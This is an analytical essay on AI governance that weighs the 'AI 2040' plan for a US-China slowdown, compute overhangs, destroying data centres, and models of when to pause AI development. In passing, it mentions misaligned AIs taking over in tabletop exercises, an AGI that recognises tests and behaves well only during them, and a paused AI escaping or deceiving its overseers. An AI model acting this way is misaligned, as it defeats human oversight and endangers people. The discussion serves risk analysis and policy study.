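Kokotajlo rejects a complete shutdown of AI development as a way to gain time for safety, mainly because he doesn't expect it to last and fears that development would resume at full speed once it ended.

Alexander compares the deal with arms control agreements. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If agreements break down like this, people should use the time this deal gives them to finish alignment work within a decade or two.

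A hidden project is another reason not to wait too long. China or the United States might keep 1.5% of the chips out of sight and use them to build a superintelligence alone. Suppose the agreement begins when superintelligence is one year of full-speed research away, and a hidden project has 1.5% of the computing power. If its methods never improved, it would need 67 years to do that year's research. But if improving algorithms let its chips do twice as much every *d* years, it would finish after *T* years, where

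*0.015 × (2^(T/d) − 1) × d ÷ ln 2 = 1*

| Time for the hidden project's efficiency to double | Years until it finishes |
|---|---|
| Never doubles | 67 |
| 3 years | 12 |
| 2 years | 9 |
| 1 year | 6 |

The much more detailed calculation in AI 2040 gives somewhat more than a decade. As the table shows, the answer depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and the hidden project could use any improvement published under the plan's open research. AI 2040 therefore calls for most progress in the permitted projects to come from extra computing power, which a hidden project can't copy. Kokotajlo adds that governments can speed up the permitted projects if they suspect that a hidden one is catching up, which they couldn't do under a shutdown.

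Ordinary progress in hardware also limits how long the agreement can last. If a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, inspectors would have to search far more than a few hundred giant buildings. Alexander thinks that stopping this progress completely could require authoritarian measures or much slower economic growth. He adds his own argument that a long delay leaves people exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent. For these reasons, the delay could last decades but not centuries.

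Kokotajlo's team has also tested the plan in tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten of these began with an informal agreement between the United States and China on something like Plan A, and they went better on average than those that began with a race. In roughly two of the ten, the players severely restricted computing power without opening up research. Few people could study the AIs, so alignment made little progress, and a few years later a new American administration lifted the restrictions. The world then rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over.

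These games illustrate how a shutdown could waste the time it gains. They are weak evidence that it would, because there were few of them and the people who ran them had designed the plan.

### The authors' odds

At publication, individual authors gave a 3–15% chance that governments would adopt Plan A or something like it, Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. By the end of July, the authors' range was 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Lawfare interviewed Kokotajlo about why he had changed his estimate so soon. The authors considered a largely unrestrained race the most likely path, at 25–50%, according to the consultancy TIMEWELL.

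Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of a total catastrophe even if governments adopted the plan. He recommends it anyway because he thinks every alternative is worse.

Friedman also cites AI 2040's estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. This is hard to reconcile with a 15% risk of catastrophe unless a failed agreement still makes people much safer than no agreement. Even if catastrophe happened only when the agreement failed, it would happen in about 31% of those cases. Yet Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under present conditions.

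Years of alignment research before the collapse could explain the difference, especially if both sides then destroyed their new data centres. Some impaired agreements might also recover. But anyone who expects a collapse to return people to where they started should estimate the risk at well above 15%.

### Whether rivals would keep to the pace

Carlsmith's example of two rival countries, with an extinction risk of 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes, helps to show when such an agreement could hold. The country's choice also depends on how much it wants to lead the world afterwards, so suppose it values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, a world they share at 0.75, and extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first. The country can then expect these values:

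| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

With these values, each country still does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts. Carlsmith contrasts it with a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement even if the other keeps it. In a stag hunt, a country that assumes its rival will cheat has a reason to cheat too, which can lead the rival to cheat as assumed.

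In this example, the country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will too. Inspectors who can account for 98.5% of the chips might well provide that much confidence. The inspectors don't have to make cheating impossible, as long as a small hidden project is unlikely to win.

The result changes if leaders think the danger is smaller. If the risks were 5%, 6% and 1%, each country could expect 0.95 from rushing alone, 0.74 from mutual restraint and 0.71 if both rushed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each would be tempted to break the agreement. Here inspections help by letting the rival see a breach and start rushing too, so a country can no longer count on rushing alone. That leaves a choice between 0.74 and 0.71, and a small loss from delaying AI's benefits would be enough to make both countries prefer the race. The plan therefore depends on both governments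 believing that the danger is large, and inspections can do little to change what they believe.

The two countries may also fail to agree on what a shared world looks like. With Carlsmith's original risk figures, a country holds back only if it values the shared world more than 56% as much as a world it leads. Alexander expects China to accept because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Two critics whom Mowshowitz discusses think China would refuse any deal that kept it in second place, and one of them adds that America would insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz agrees that terms acceptable to both would be hard to find at best, but notes that many treaties looked impossible until shortly before they were signed.

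Friedman objects that AI 2040 confuses a system that governments could verify with one they would agree to. He argues that a scenario meant to test a policy can't just assume the political change the policy needs. Kokotajlo replies to such doubts that even experts in Washington can't predict what will be politically possible once AI has transformed the world. That is a fair point about the experts, but the same uncertainty applies to the hope in AI 2040 that politics will move in the plan's direction.

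Kokotajlo has since changed the order of the steps and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese developers. The group published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 30, TIMEWELL reports.

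An agreement that both governments kept could still fail if someone discovered a much more efficient kind of AI. The inspections depend on dangerous AI needing enormous numbers of chips. If Byrnes is right that one gaming chip may be enough, nobody could enforce the limit, and open research might spread the discovery faster. Supporters of the plan reply that most improvements in algorithms have depended on a lot of computing power. This was true of language models, but Byrnes's argument is about a different kind of AI.

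### Too slow or too fast

Maxwell Tabarrok, one of the critics in Mowshowitz's survey, thinks a slowdown would gain little. He asks what researchers could have learned about making Mythos safe if AI development had paused in 2023, and argues that alignment has improved alongside capability because customers want AI they can control. Chain-of-thought monitoring supports his argument, since it wasn't possible until reasoning models existed. But this is a better argument against a pause in 2023 than against Plan A. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, replied that Plan A lets companies scale up quickly to AI as capable as top experts before the pause. Researchers would then have very advanced systems to study.

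Other critics worry about freedom. Ramez Naam accepts that AI 2040 is meant to prevent authoritarianism, but thinks its controls on computing would produce it and would violate the spirit of the constitutional protections for speech and privacy. Kokotajlo argues that the plan makes dictatorship harder, because several companies in several countries would have similar AI and everyone could see what values their developers had trained into it. This might not be enough. In one of the team's exercises, the players aligned AI, but the US president still became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

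Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the dispute depends mainly on how capable AI will become. He would oppose the plan if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be much closer to its supporters if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030. Since he is confident of neither, he suggests that the two sides agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep to the agreement, because AI developers have already crossed many supposed red lines with little hesitation. High unemployment would also be a poor trigger if AI research speeds up long before the rest of the economy does.

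MIRI considers the plan much too fast. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development until it can continue without catastrophic risk. The agreement would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, with no rising limit and no target date, but people could keep using today's AI.

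Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. He expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to reach wrong answers because they will be reluctant to accept the right one. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods. Still, he thinks an attempt at the plan might produce evidence that convinced world leaders to shut AI development down. Kokotajlo says he might support a shutdown if it proved more feasible and stable than he expects. Plan A and a shutdown both need governments to find the chips and inspect the data centres, so governments could start that work before choosing between them.

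## Whether growth beforehand makes the later explosion faster

*AI 2040* proposes holding the most capable AI at a fixed level for years while the economy grows explosively. Much of that growth would consist of chips, power plants and robots, which would remain when the limit ended. Anyone who then tried to build superintelligence would have far more of these than someone who had tried before the limit began. A slowdown meant to make AI safer could therefore make the later intelligence explosion much faster.

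### How an overhang builds up

A *compute overhang* is computing power that exists but that nobody yet uses for the most capable AI. The chips may be in use for other work, such as answering customers' questions or designing drugs, as long as their owners could switch them to building better AI.

Suppose the world's computing power for AI doubles every year. If governments don't limit AI's capabilities, developers use the new chips as they arrive, and AI improves gradually. If governments instead hold the best AI at a fixed level for seven years but let companies keep building data centres, computing power grows to 128 times its original level. If the limit then ends overnight, developers can use all of that computing power at once.

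The first training run after the limit could be very large. In Greenblatt's example, superintelligence needed only about three times as much computing power as the first AI to transform the economy, so developers with 128 times as much could skip every model in between. They could also run many more experiments and many more AI researchers to design them.

Progress wouldn't be 128 times as fast, though. Many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and researchers try their most promising ideas first, so extra experiments teach them less. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), an essay by Davidson. If computing power grows by a factor of *C*, this rule gives

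*speed = 5^(log₁₀ C)*, or roughly *C*^0.7

With 128 times the computing power, the explosion would be about 30 times as fast, so one that would have taken a year would take about 12 days.

A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If researchers must wait a week to see the result of an attempt, more chips won't shorten that wait. The table shows what happens if four weeks of a year-long explosion are spent waiting like this and the rest speeds up by the AI Futures Project's rule.

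| Growth in computing power | Speed by the rule | Length of explosion | Length with four weeks of fixed waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 52 weeks | 52 weeks |
| 10 times | 5 | 10 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 128 times | 30 | 12 days | 6 weeks |
| 10,000 times | 625 | 14 hours | 4 weeks |

Even with the waits, an overhang shortens a year to about a month. But beyond a certain point more chips hardly matter, so anyone who predicts an explosion lasting a day has to assume that AI can get around almost every wait immediately. The rule is only an estimate, and nobody has been able to test it with 10,000 times as many chips.

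Factories and robots built beforehand could also make the later explosion faster. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop in which AI writes better AI software from one in which AI designs better chips. An economy full of automated factories could manufacture those chips much sooner than today's economy could.

### The argument for building AI early

In 2023 Altman cited overhang, the buildup of unused computing power, as a reason to build AGI soon. If developers reach AGI when they are already using nearly all the computing power they can get, the next large improvement has to wait for new chips. If AGI comes later, more computing power may be sitting unused. On this view, a laboratory that trains the largest model it can afford makes takeoff more gradual, because it leaves less unused computing power for anyone to exploit suddenly.

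Whether long timelines lead to a large overhang depends on *why* AGI comes later. If nobody trains large models for ten years, a large overhang will build up. But if AGI takes ten more years because it is hard to build, and companies train the largest models they can throughout, they will use the chips as they arrive and no large overhang will build up.

A simpler reply is that the overhang was already large in 2023, because companies could still increase their spending on computing enormously. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to designs better suited to AI.

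Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, expect America's largest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or about 2% of US GDP. If someone had built AGI in 2023, companies would still have had most of this expansion ahead of them.

Davidson's model also counts against Altman's argument. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), takeoff is significantly faster if AGI requires less computing power to train. A developer who reaches AGI with less computing power can still use far more on its successors.

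Some of that room wasn't strictly an overhang, because the chips didn't exist yet. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that larger data centres take longer to prepare, and that investors would rather increase their spending in stages than risk a huge sum at once. AGI in 2023 might therefore have led to a few years of rapid building instead of a leap within weeks. This partly defends Altman's argument, though it relies on slow construction rather than a small overhang.

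Altman's own plans would have made chips more plentiful. Epoch AI reports that he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, and that investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Chips that developers use immediately don't add to an overhang. But if AGI had turned out to need a new idea, those chips would already have been available to whoever found it.

Altman's argument is stronger now than when he made it. A tenfold increase in spending by the largest American companies would take about 20% of US GDP, so spending has much less room to grow than it did then. But because spending is already so high, a pause in AI development could now create an overhang if construction continued. If computing power doubled during a year-long pause, then under the AI Futures Project's rule, an explosion that would have taken a year would take a little over seven months.

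### Fuel for a failed agreement

Altman used the overhang to argue for an early start, whereas Davidson uses it to criticise one way of slowing down. Davidson thinks people will have to slow AI progress at some point and is sympathetic to *AI 2040*, but he objects that *AI 2040* would restrain software while letting hardware grow. He compares this to stopping a fire at a city's gates and then filling the city with dry tinder.

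In the scenario, computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by between 1.3 and 2 times a year until 2040. Davidson rounds this to a hundredfold increase by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own rule, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and a day or less in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

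Algorithms would accumulate as well. Companies could keep inventing new ones, and the countries in the agreement would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using the banned algorithms immediately.

Davidson also expects more companies and countries to become capable of a very fast explosion during the 2030s. Each would have to worry that another might secretly build superintelligence within a week, and might be tempted to build it first. The overhang could therefore help cause the agreement to collapse, which is what would make the overhang dangerous. *AI 2040* estimates that the agreement is about as likely as not to fail or be seriously impaired.

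How much this matters depends on what would have happened without an agreement. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion in 2030 were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction were 10% and a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion through software alone, ten years of building chips could remove that protection. The objection is therefore most serious for people who are fairly optimistic about AI, who are also the least likely to want *AI 2040*'s slowdown.

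### Destroying the new data centres

Kokotajlo acknowledged this problem to 80,000 Hours, saying that developers who were one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033. The plan would address this by letting the United States and China destroy each other's new data centres if the agreement collapsed. That would leave both with roughly the computing power they had at the start, so a renewed race would begin from about the same place.

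The two countries would build the new data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that destroying them would be less likely to start a war. Each country's new chips would also stop working if the other withdrew its permission. The authors call this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction".

Davidson doubts that governments would detect a breach and respond fast enough when an explosion might last only days. He worries even more that they wouldn't want to respond. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that fires first expects retaliation. Under this agreement, the country that has kept its word must strike first, and it expects to lose its own data centres in return, so fear of retaliation protects the country that cheated.

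Davidson thinks countries would have to give up their chip factories and robots as well as their data centres, because a country that kept its factories and robots could quickly rebuild. By then, these would make up most of the physical economy. China would also fall further behind the United States. Under the plan, it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but the reserves that both sides could keep would leave it with only a tenth as much.

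Suppose a government thinks losing all this would be a twentieth as bad as human extinction. It should carry out the threat only if doing so would reduce the risk of extinction by more than five percentage points. If the economy later depends on AI so heavily that the loss would be a fifth as bad, the threshold rises to 20 points. Growth would thus make the threat less believable as well as making an explosion faster.

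Kokotajlo replied that the cost is *supposed* to be high, since otherwise governments might destroy data centres over a tariff dispute. At a high cost, they would act only if something frightened them more than losing much of their economy. If they did nothing, it would probably be because alignment had made real progress and they thought the risk was fairly low. He thinks even this would be much better than the present course, because people would have had several more years to study and criticise the companies' safety claims.

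This reply depends on governments' fear roughly matching the real danger. Kokotajlo admits it might not, and says his greatest concern about the whole plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous. Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without waiting for human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but people would have to trust AI with the decision before they had finished the alignment research the agreement was meant to allow.

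### Limiting chips instead

Davidson proposes banning the construction of new chips and chip factories, and then letting AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement failed, developers might have better algorithms than before, but they would not have a hundred times as many chips, because they would still have to build them.

Davidson admits that more computing power is probably a safer way to improve AI than better software. Developers with plenty of chips can use large models that reason in words people can read, while those with few may need smaller models that reason in "neuralese", an internal code that people can't read. New algorithms are also more likely than new chips to reach a secret project. Davidson would reduce this risk by improving security and favouring algorithms that need a lot of computing power.

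Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but for now he leans towards starting with software, mainly because it's easier to change course later. If researchers can't make the resulting models trustworthy, governments can allow more chips. But if governments start with hardware and then discover that they can't enforce the agreement, they will have to persuade people to destroy extremely valuable data centres.

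Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours he would be "very happy" with this version. He still prefers to let hardware grow, partly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than larger versions of a familiar kind. Extra chips could also cover the "safety tax", the additional computing power that a safe method needs. If that method needs ten times as much, a country whose supply grows tenfold in two years will soon have enough, whereas one with a fixed supply has to accept much slower progress.

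Each proposal leaves behind something that could speed up a renewed race. Governments could destroy chips but may be unwilling to, and they couldn't make people forget algorithms. Chips take years to build in large numbers, which is a good reason to limit them early, before economies depend on them.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant suggested the more drastic step of dismantling the chip factories and the machines that equip them. The participant estimated that rebuilding everything and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years. Someone replied that this might be as good as *AI 2040*'s plan or better, but warned that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world where nobody else had many.

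### What people know when the explosion starts

Peter McCluskey, who largely endorses *AI 2040*, questions Davidson's assumption that the speed of the explosion is a major cause of the danger. He thinks the risk may depend more on how well people understand alignment when the explosion begins. He expects that understanding to improve gradually during the agreement, so although a later explosion would be faster, people would be better prepared for it. He adds that the explosion needn't go as fast as possible, because people and AIs would both have some influence over its pace. He remains uncertain how risky it is to let computing power grow.

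Suppose that making superintelligence safe takes 100 units of alignment work. People have done 40 by 2030 and would do another 40 during a year-long explosion. Under an agreement that delays the explosion, they do five units a year. But if the agreement collapses, the explosion is so fast that they can do almost no more work.

| | Work done before the explosion | Work done during it | Work left undone |
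|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, explosion in 2030 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Agreement collapses in 2033 | 55 | 2 | 43 |
| Agreement collapses in 2040 | 90 | 0 | 10 |

In this example, an agreement leaves people worse off than no agreement if it collapses after three years, as Davidson fears, but better off if it lasts more than about eight, as McCluskey hopes. The early 2030s would be an especially bad time for *AI 2040*'s agreement to fail, because computing power grows fastest then and the largest effort on alignment comes later.

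The extra chips could also speed up alignment research. If it also went 25 times as fast, people would still do 40 units during the explosion in 2033, leaving only five undone. But that would require a developer in a race to give alignment its share of the chips, and some of the work might involve waits that more chips couldn't shorten.

### When growth speeds up what follows

An overhang can grow even in an ordinary economy, because chips get cheaper. Suppose governments hold the best AI at a fixed level for seven years, a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, and companies spend a constant share of output on it. By the AI Futures Project's rule, an explosion that would have taken a year at the start would then take this long:

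| Annual economic growth | Growth in computing power over seven years | Length of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8 times | 12 weeks |
| 19% | 21 times | 6 weeks |
| 83% | 431 times | 5 days |

Seven years of moderate growth at 19% would make the explosion about twice as fast as seven years of ordinary growth would. This is a drawback, but a much smaller one than that of growth at 83%, roughly the pace in *AI 2040*. Even at 3% growth, waiting seven years would make the explosion about four times as fast as it would be with no wait.

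These figures apply only if governments hold back AI's capability while chips accumulate, and the limit then ends suddenly. In an unplanned phase of moderate growth, developers would use new chips to build better AI as the chips arrived, so few would be left unused to power a later jump. That would make takeoff more gradual than if the chips had gone unused, as Altman argued. But AI could still speed up its own development, so using the chips early wouldn't guarantee a slow explosion.

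A new kind of AI would be an exception. One reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* thinks that language models learn new skills too slowly to cause an explosion soon, but that the money they earn pays for data centres that a better algorithm could use. If Byrnes is right that such an algorithm exists, whoever discovered it would have a large overhang to exploit, even after a phase in which developers used every chip.

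An arranged phase could make the later explosion slower if governments limited chips as well as capability, or raised the limit on capability in small steps. If developers could double the computing power behind their best AI only once every six months, a 128-fold overhang would take three and a half years to use up. Raising the limit in steps works only if governments can keep enforcing it, because the unused overhang would remain if the agreement failed halfway through. Limiting chips depends less on an agreement lasting, but it would mean giving up much of the growth that was supposed to make the slowdown attractive.

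## When delay is worth most

Governments that can hold AI back for only a few years have to choose when to do it. They could act now, while there is plenty of time to change course, or wait until safety researchers have systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

In 2023 a participant in a LessWrong discussion described improving today's AI as exchanging early time for later time. Everyone loses time at first but regains some later, because the easy improvements have already been made and investment, chip production and staff training all take time. Suppose that making today's AI look a year more advanced brings the whole timeline forward by only half a year. People then lose one early year and regain half a late one, so they break even if a late year is worth twice as much as an early one.

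Suppose people lose one early year and regain a share *r* of it later. If a late year is worth *v* early ones, their net gain is the equivalent of *r* × *v* − 1 early years.

| Value of a late year | A quarter comes back | Half comes back | Three-quarters comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 early year | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 early years | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 4 early years | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 10 early years | +1.5 | +4 | +6.5 |

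Reversing the signs in the table gives the value of slowing down by a year now, if an overhang then speeds up later progress. An early slowdown does harm if a late year is worth four early ones and faster progress later makes up half of the year's delay.

The participant thought most safety work so far was worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to the danger, though the gap between average years was smaller. Even so, the participant judged in the same comment that faster progress had probably become harmful around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, because losing early years no longer mattered so little.

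There is little evidence about how much of the time lost by hurrying is regained through slower progress later. One reply described preliminary data on AI and other technologies in which a large advance had no visible effect on the later rate of progress. If no time is regained, hurrying loses a full year no matter how valuable late years are. But the data set was small and probably incomplete, and the analysis was far from rigorous. According to another reply, late years may not be so valuable, because people who become alarmed about AI sometimes respond by building it faster.

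### How long to wait

A simple model shows how long a delay should last. Suppose superintelligence would cause a catastrophe with probability *P*₀ if someone launched it today, and safety research reduces that probability at a steady rate *k*. After *t* years it is

*P = P₀ e^(−kt)*

Meanwhile people die of other causes at a rate *m*. The chance that someone alive today lives until the launch and survives it is

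*(1 − P) e^(−mt)*

Waiting another year reduces the risk of catastrophe by about *kP*. It also costs about *m*(1 − *P*), the chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have gone well. The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

*P = m ÷ (k + m)*

If *P*₀ is 50% and *m* is 2.5% a year, which corresponds to an average of 40 more years of life, the model gives these results:

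| Rate of safety progress, *k* | Wait | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | None | 50% | 50% |
| 5% a year | 8 years | 33% | 54% |
| 10% a year | 9 years | 20% | 64% |
| 50% a year | 5 years | 5% | 85% |
| 100% a year | 3 years | 2% | 90% |

Faster safety progress always lowers the final risk, but it doesn't always lengthen the wait. Waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths if research is very slow, and soon achieves most of what it can if research is very fast. The longest wait, a little over nine years, comes when *k* is about 8%.

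This supports the hope that people will use AI to make later AI safe. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, human researchers can reduce it at a rate of 10% a year, AI could help them raise that rate to 50%, and politicians will tolerate five years of delay in total. If researchers use all five years before AI can help, the risk falls to 30%. If they use two years before and three after, it falls to 9%. If they save all five until AI can help, it falls to 4%. The gain comes entirely from the higher rate, *k*, so it disappears if AI speeds up capabilities research but not safety research.

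### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom (2026) develops a much fuller version of this model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. The second figure is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If *x* is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching now gives people a longer expected life than never launching if

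*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The 97% threshold depends on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%. It also applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching, so it doesn't show that people should accept a 97% risk when waiting could reduce it.

For the choice between launching now and launching later, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays:

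| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A fall of 50% a year here means that the risk halves every year. This is faster than a *k* of 50% in the simple model, so the wait is 3.9 years rather than about five.

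Bostrom then adds that people should usually wait longer if they value the near future more than the distant future, but less if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. With both adjustments and some aversion to gambling with one's life, people should launch when the risk reaches about 21%, close to the simple model's 20%, if it starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

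The best date also differs from person to person. In the simple model with a *k* of 10%, someone who expects to live ten more years should want to launch immediately, when the risk is 50%, while someone who expects to live 60 more should want to wait more than 12 years, until the risk has fallen to 14%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have reason to want superintelligence sooner. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, favours an earlier launch.

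### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

So far the rate of safety progress has been constant. Bostrom expects it to jump once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and get its help. He divides the time after that point into four phases, with illustrative rates:

| Phase | Length | Fall in risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 5 years, in one scenario | 5% |
| First tests of the real system | 0.3 years | 70% |
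| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% |
| Basic research | No limit | 2% |

At these rates, the risk falls by 30% in the first three and a half months after AGI, but by only 23% in the five years before it. If the initial risk was 50%, the optimal pause in Bostrom's model is 1.3 years after AGI, ending exactly when the fast progress does. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, it would be best to skip the five years before it and still pause for 1.3 years afterwards. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting to AGI quickly, then slowing down before deploying it fully.

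The motto depends on the jump in safety progress, which nobody has measured. The jump would be smaller if an AGI could recognise tests and behave well only during them. Bostrom models imperfect tests, which often expose a terrible system but can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Their results can justify a shorter or longer wait. In one scenario, testing lengthened the average pause from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowered the risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortened the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raised the risk from 15% to 17%, because people no longer waited for systems that kept passing.

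A pause also becomes less attractive if the world grows more dangerous during it. Bostrom thinks AI just short of AGI is more likely to raise death rates than lower them, for example by making biological weapons easier to build, while new medicines would need years of trials. A long phase of moderate growth might change this if weaker AI produced effective treatments for ageing, because far fewer people would die while waiting. In Bostrom's scenario that starts with AGI and a 50% risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates fall to the level he expects after superintelligence.

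Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong in practice, so none of this amounts to recommending a particular launch date. For example, if governments pause too early and nothing seems to come of it, they may be unwilling to pause again when it would help most. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the current leader, whoever it is, is ahead by a few months at most.

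### Counting future generations

All of Bostrom's results count only people who are now alive. He deliberately left the interests of future generations for later work. Excluding them has a large effect on the answer, because human extinction would also prevent every later life.

One critic on LessWrong showed how much the limit leaves out by comparing two launches. The first has a 97% chance of killing everyone. The second is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest very long lives. The two come out equally good in the go/no-go calculation, because each person has a 3% chance of surviving either way. Most people would consider the second monstrous, but the first is worse if you care even slightly about the future, because survivors of the second could rebuild.

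The same critic suspected that a model that counts only the living would imply another delay every time someone used it. The simple model doesn't, because it sets a risk level for launching, and the risk keeps falling while people wait. Bostrom does worry about a related political problem, in which the people in charge are always healthy enough to benefit from waiting, so each new group could postpone the launch again.

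The simple model can also count future generations. Deaths from old age then matter much less, because new people are born, and the main cost of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. Suppose nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, and superintelligence would remove them. Replacing the 2.5% death rate with this 0.1% gives much longer waits:

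| Rate of safety progress | Counting people now alive | Counting future generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 9 years, 20% risk | 39 years, 1% risk |
| 50% a year | 5 years, 5% risk | 11 years, 0.2% risk |

A 2003 paper by Bostrom similarly showed that even a very long delay can be best for humanity as a whole if it makes extinction less likely. But *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that a delay tends to reduce the total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks. The delay also has to make AI safer. If research reduced the risk from AI by only 0.1% a year, launching immediately at a 50% risk would be best under the simple model, even with future generations included.

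### When waiting is itself dangerous

A developer that pauses with a very capable AI still has that AI, which could escape or deceive its overseers during the pause. The simple model omits this danger because in it, AI is harmless until someone launches it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* therefore separates *state hazard*, the danger of having an AI of a given ability, from *step hazard*, the danger of building a more capable one. A pause stops step hazard but prolongs state hazard.

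In the paper's main scenario, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project. The value of pausing for a month is roughly

*(safety knowledge gained × danger still ahead) − danger of standing still*

At the start of takeoff, nearly all the danger is still ahead and the current AI is fairly harmless. A one-month pause at that point lowers the total risk from 75% to about 72%. Near the end, little of the danger is still ahead, so new knowledge can't reduce the risk much, and staying at the current level of AI is very dangerous. With the usual effort on safety, a pause that begins after month 16 makes a catastrophe more likely.

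This seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to pause late. The paper tests what would have to be true for a late pause to be better, using a 12-month pause in which developers move computing power from capabilities research to safety:

| Safety research | Best month to start the pause | Risk if it starts in month 0 | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive throughout, and knowledge lasts | 0 | 15% | 15% |
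| Three times as productive by the end, and knowledge lasts | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Equally productive, but half of early knowledge becomes useless | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive, and half of early knowledge becomes useless | 9 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting to pause is clearly better only if research becomes much more productive and much of the early knowledge stops applying. Even then, the best time to start the pause is halfway through takeoff, and waiting until then lowers the risk by only three percentage points. A developer who isn't sure when the halfway point will be has good reason to pause too early rather than too late.

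The disagreement with Bostrom is smaller than it looks, because "early" in this model means early in takeoff. The Automated Coder arrives in month 0, so AI can already do much of the work of safety research by then. By the reasoning in the LessWrong exchange, that makes it a much better time to pause than 2023 was. Bostrom would start his pause later, but he doesn't include the danger of keeping an AGI in a laboratory while researchers test it, and the larger that danger is, the earlier the pause should start.

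The scenario's numbers come from forecasters' judgments and convenient assumptions, not measurements. The scenario puts three-quarters of the danger in the last three months of takeoff, which makes late delay look especially bad. If the danger were spread more evenly, more of it would come before a pause, whether early or late, and less would be left to avoid, so the exact months would change.

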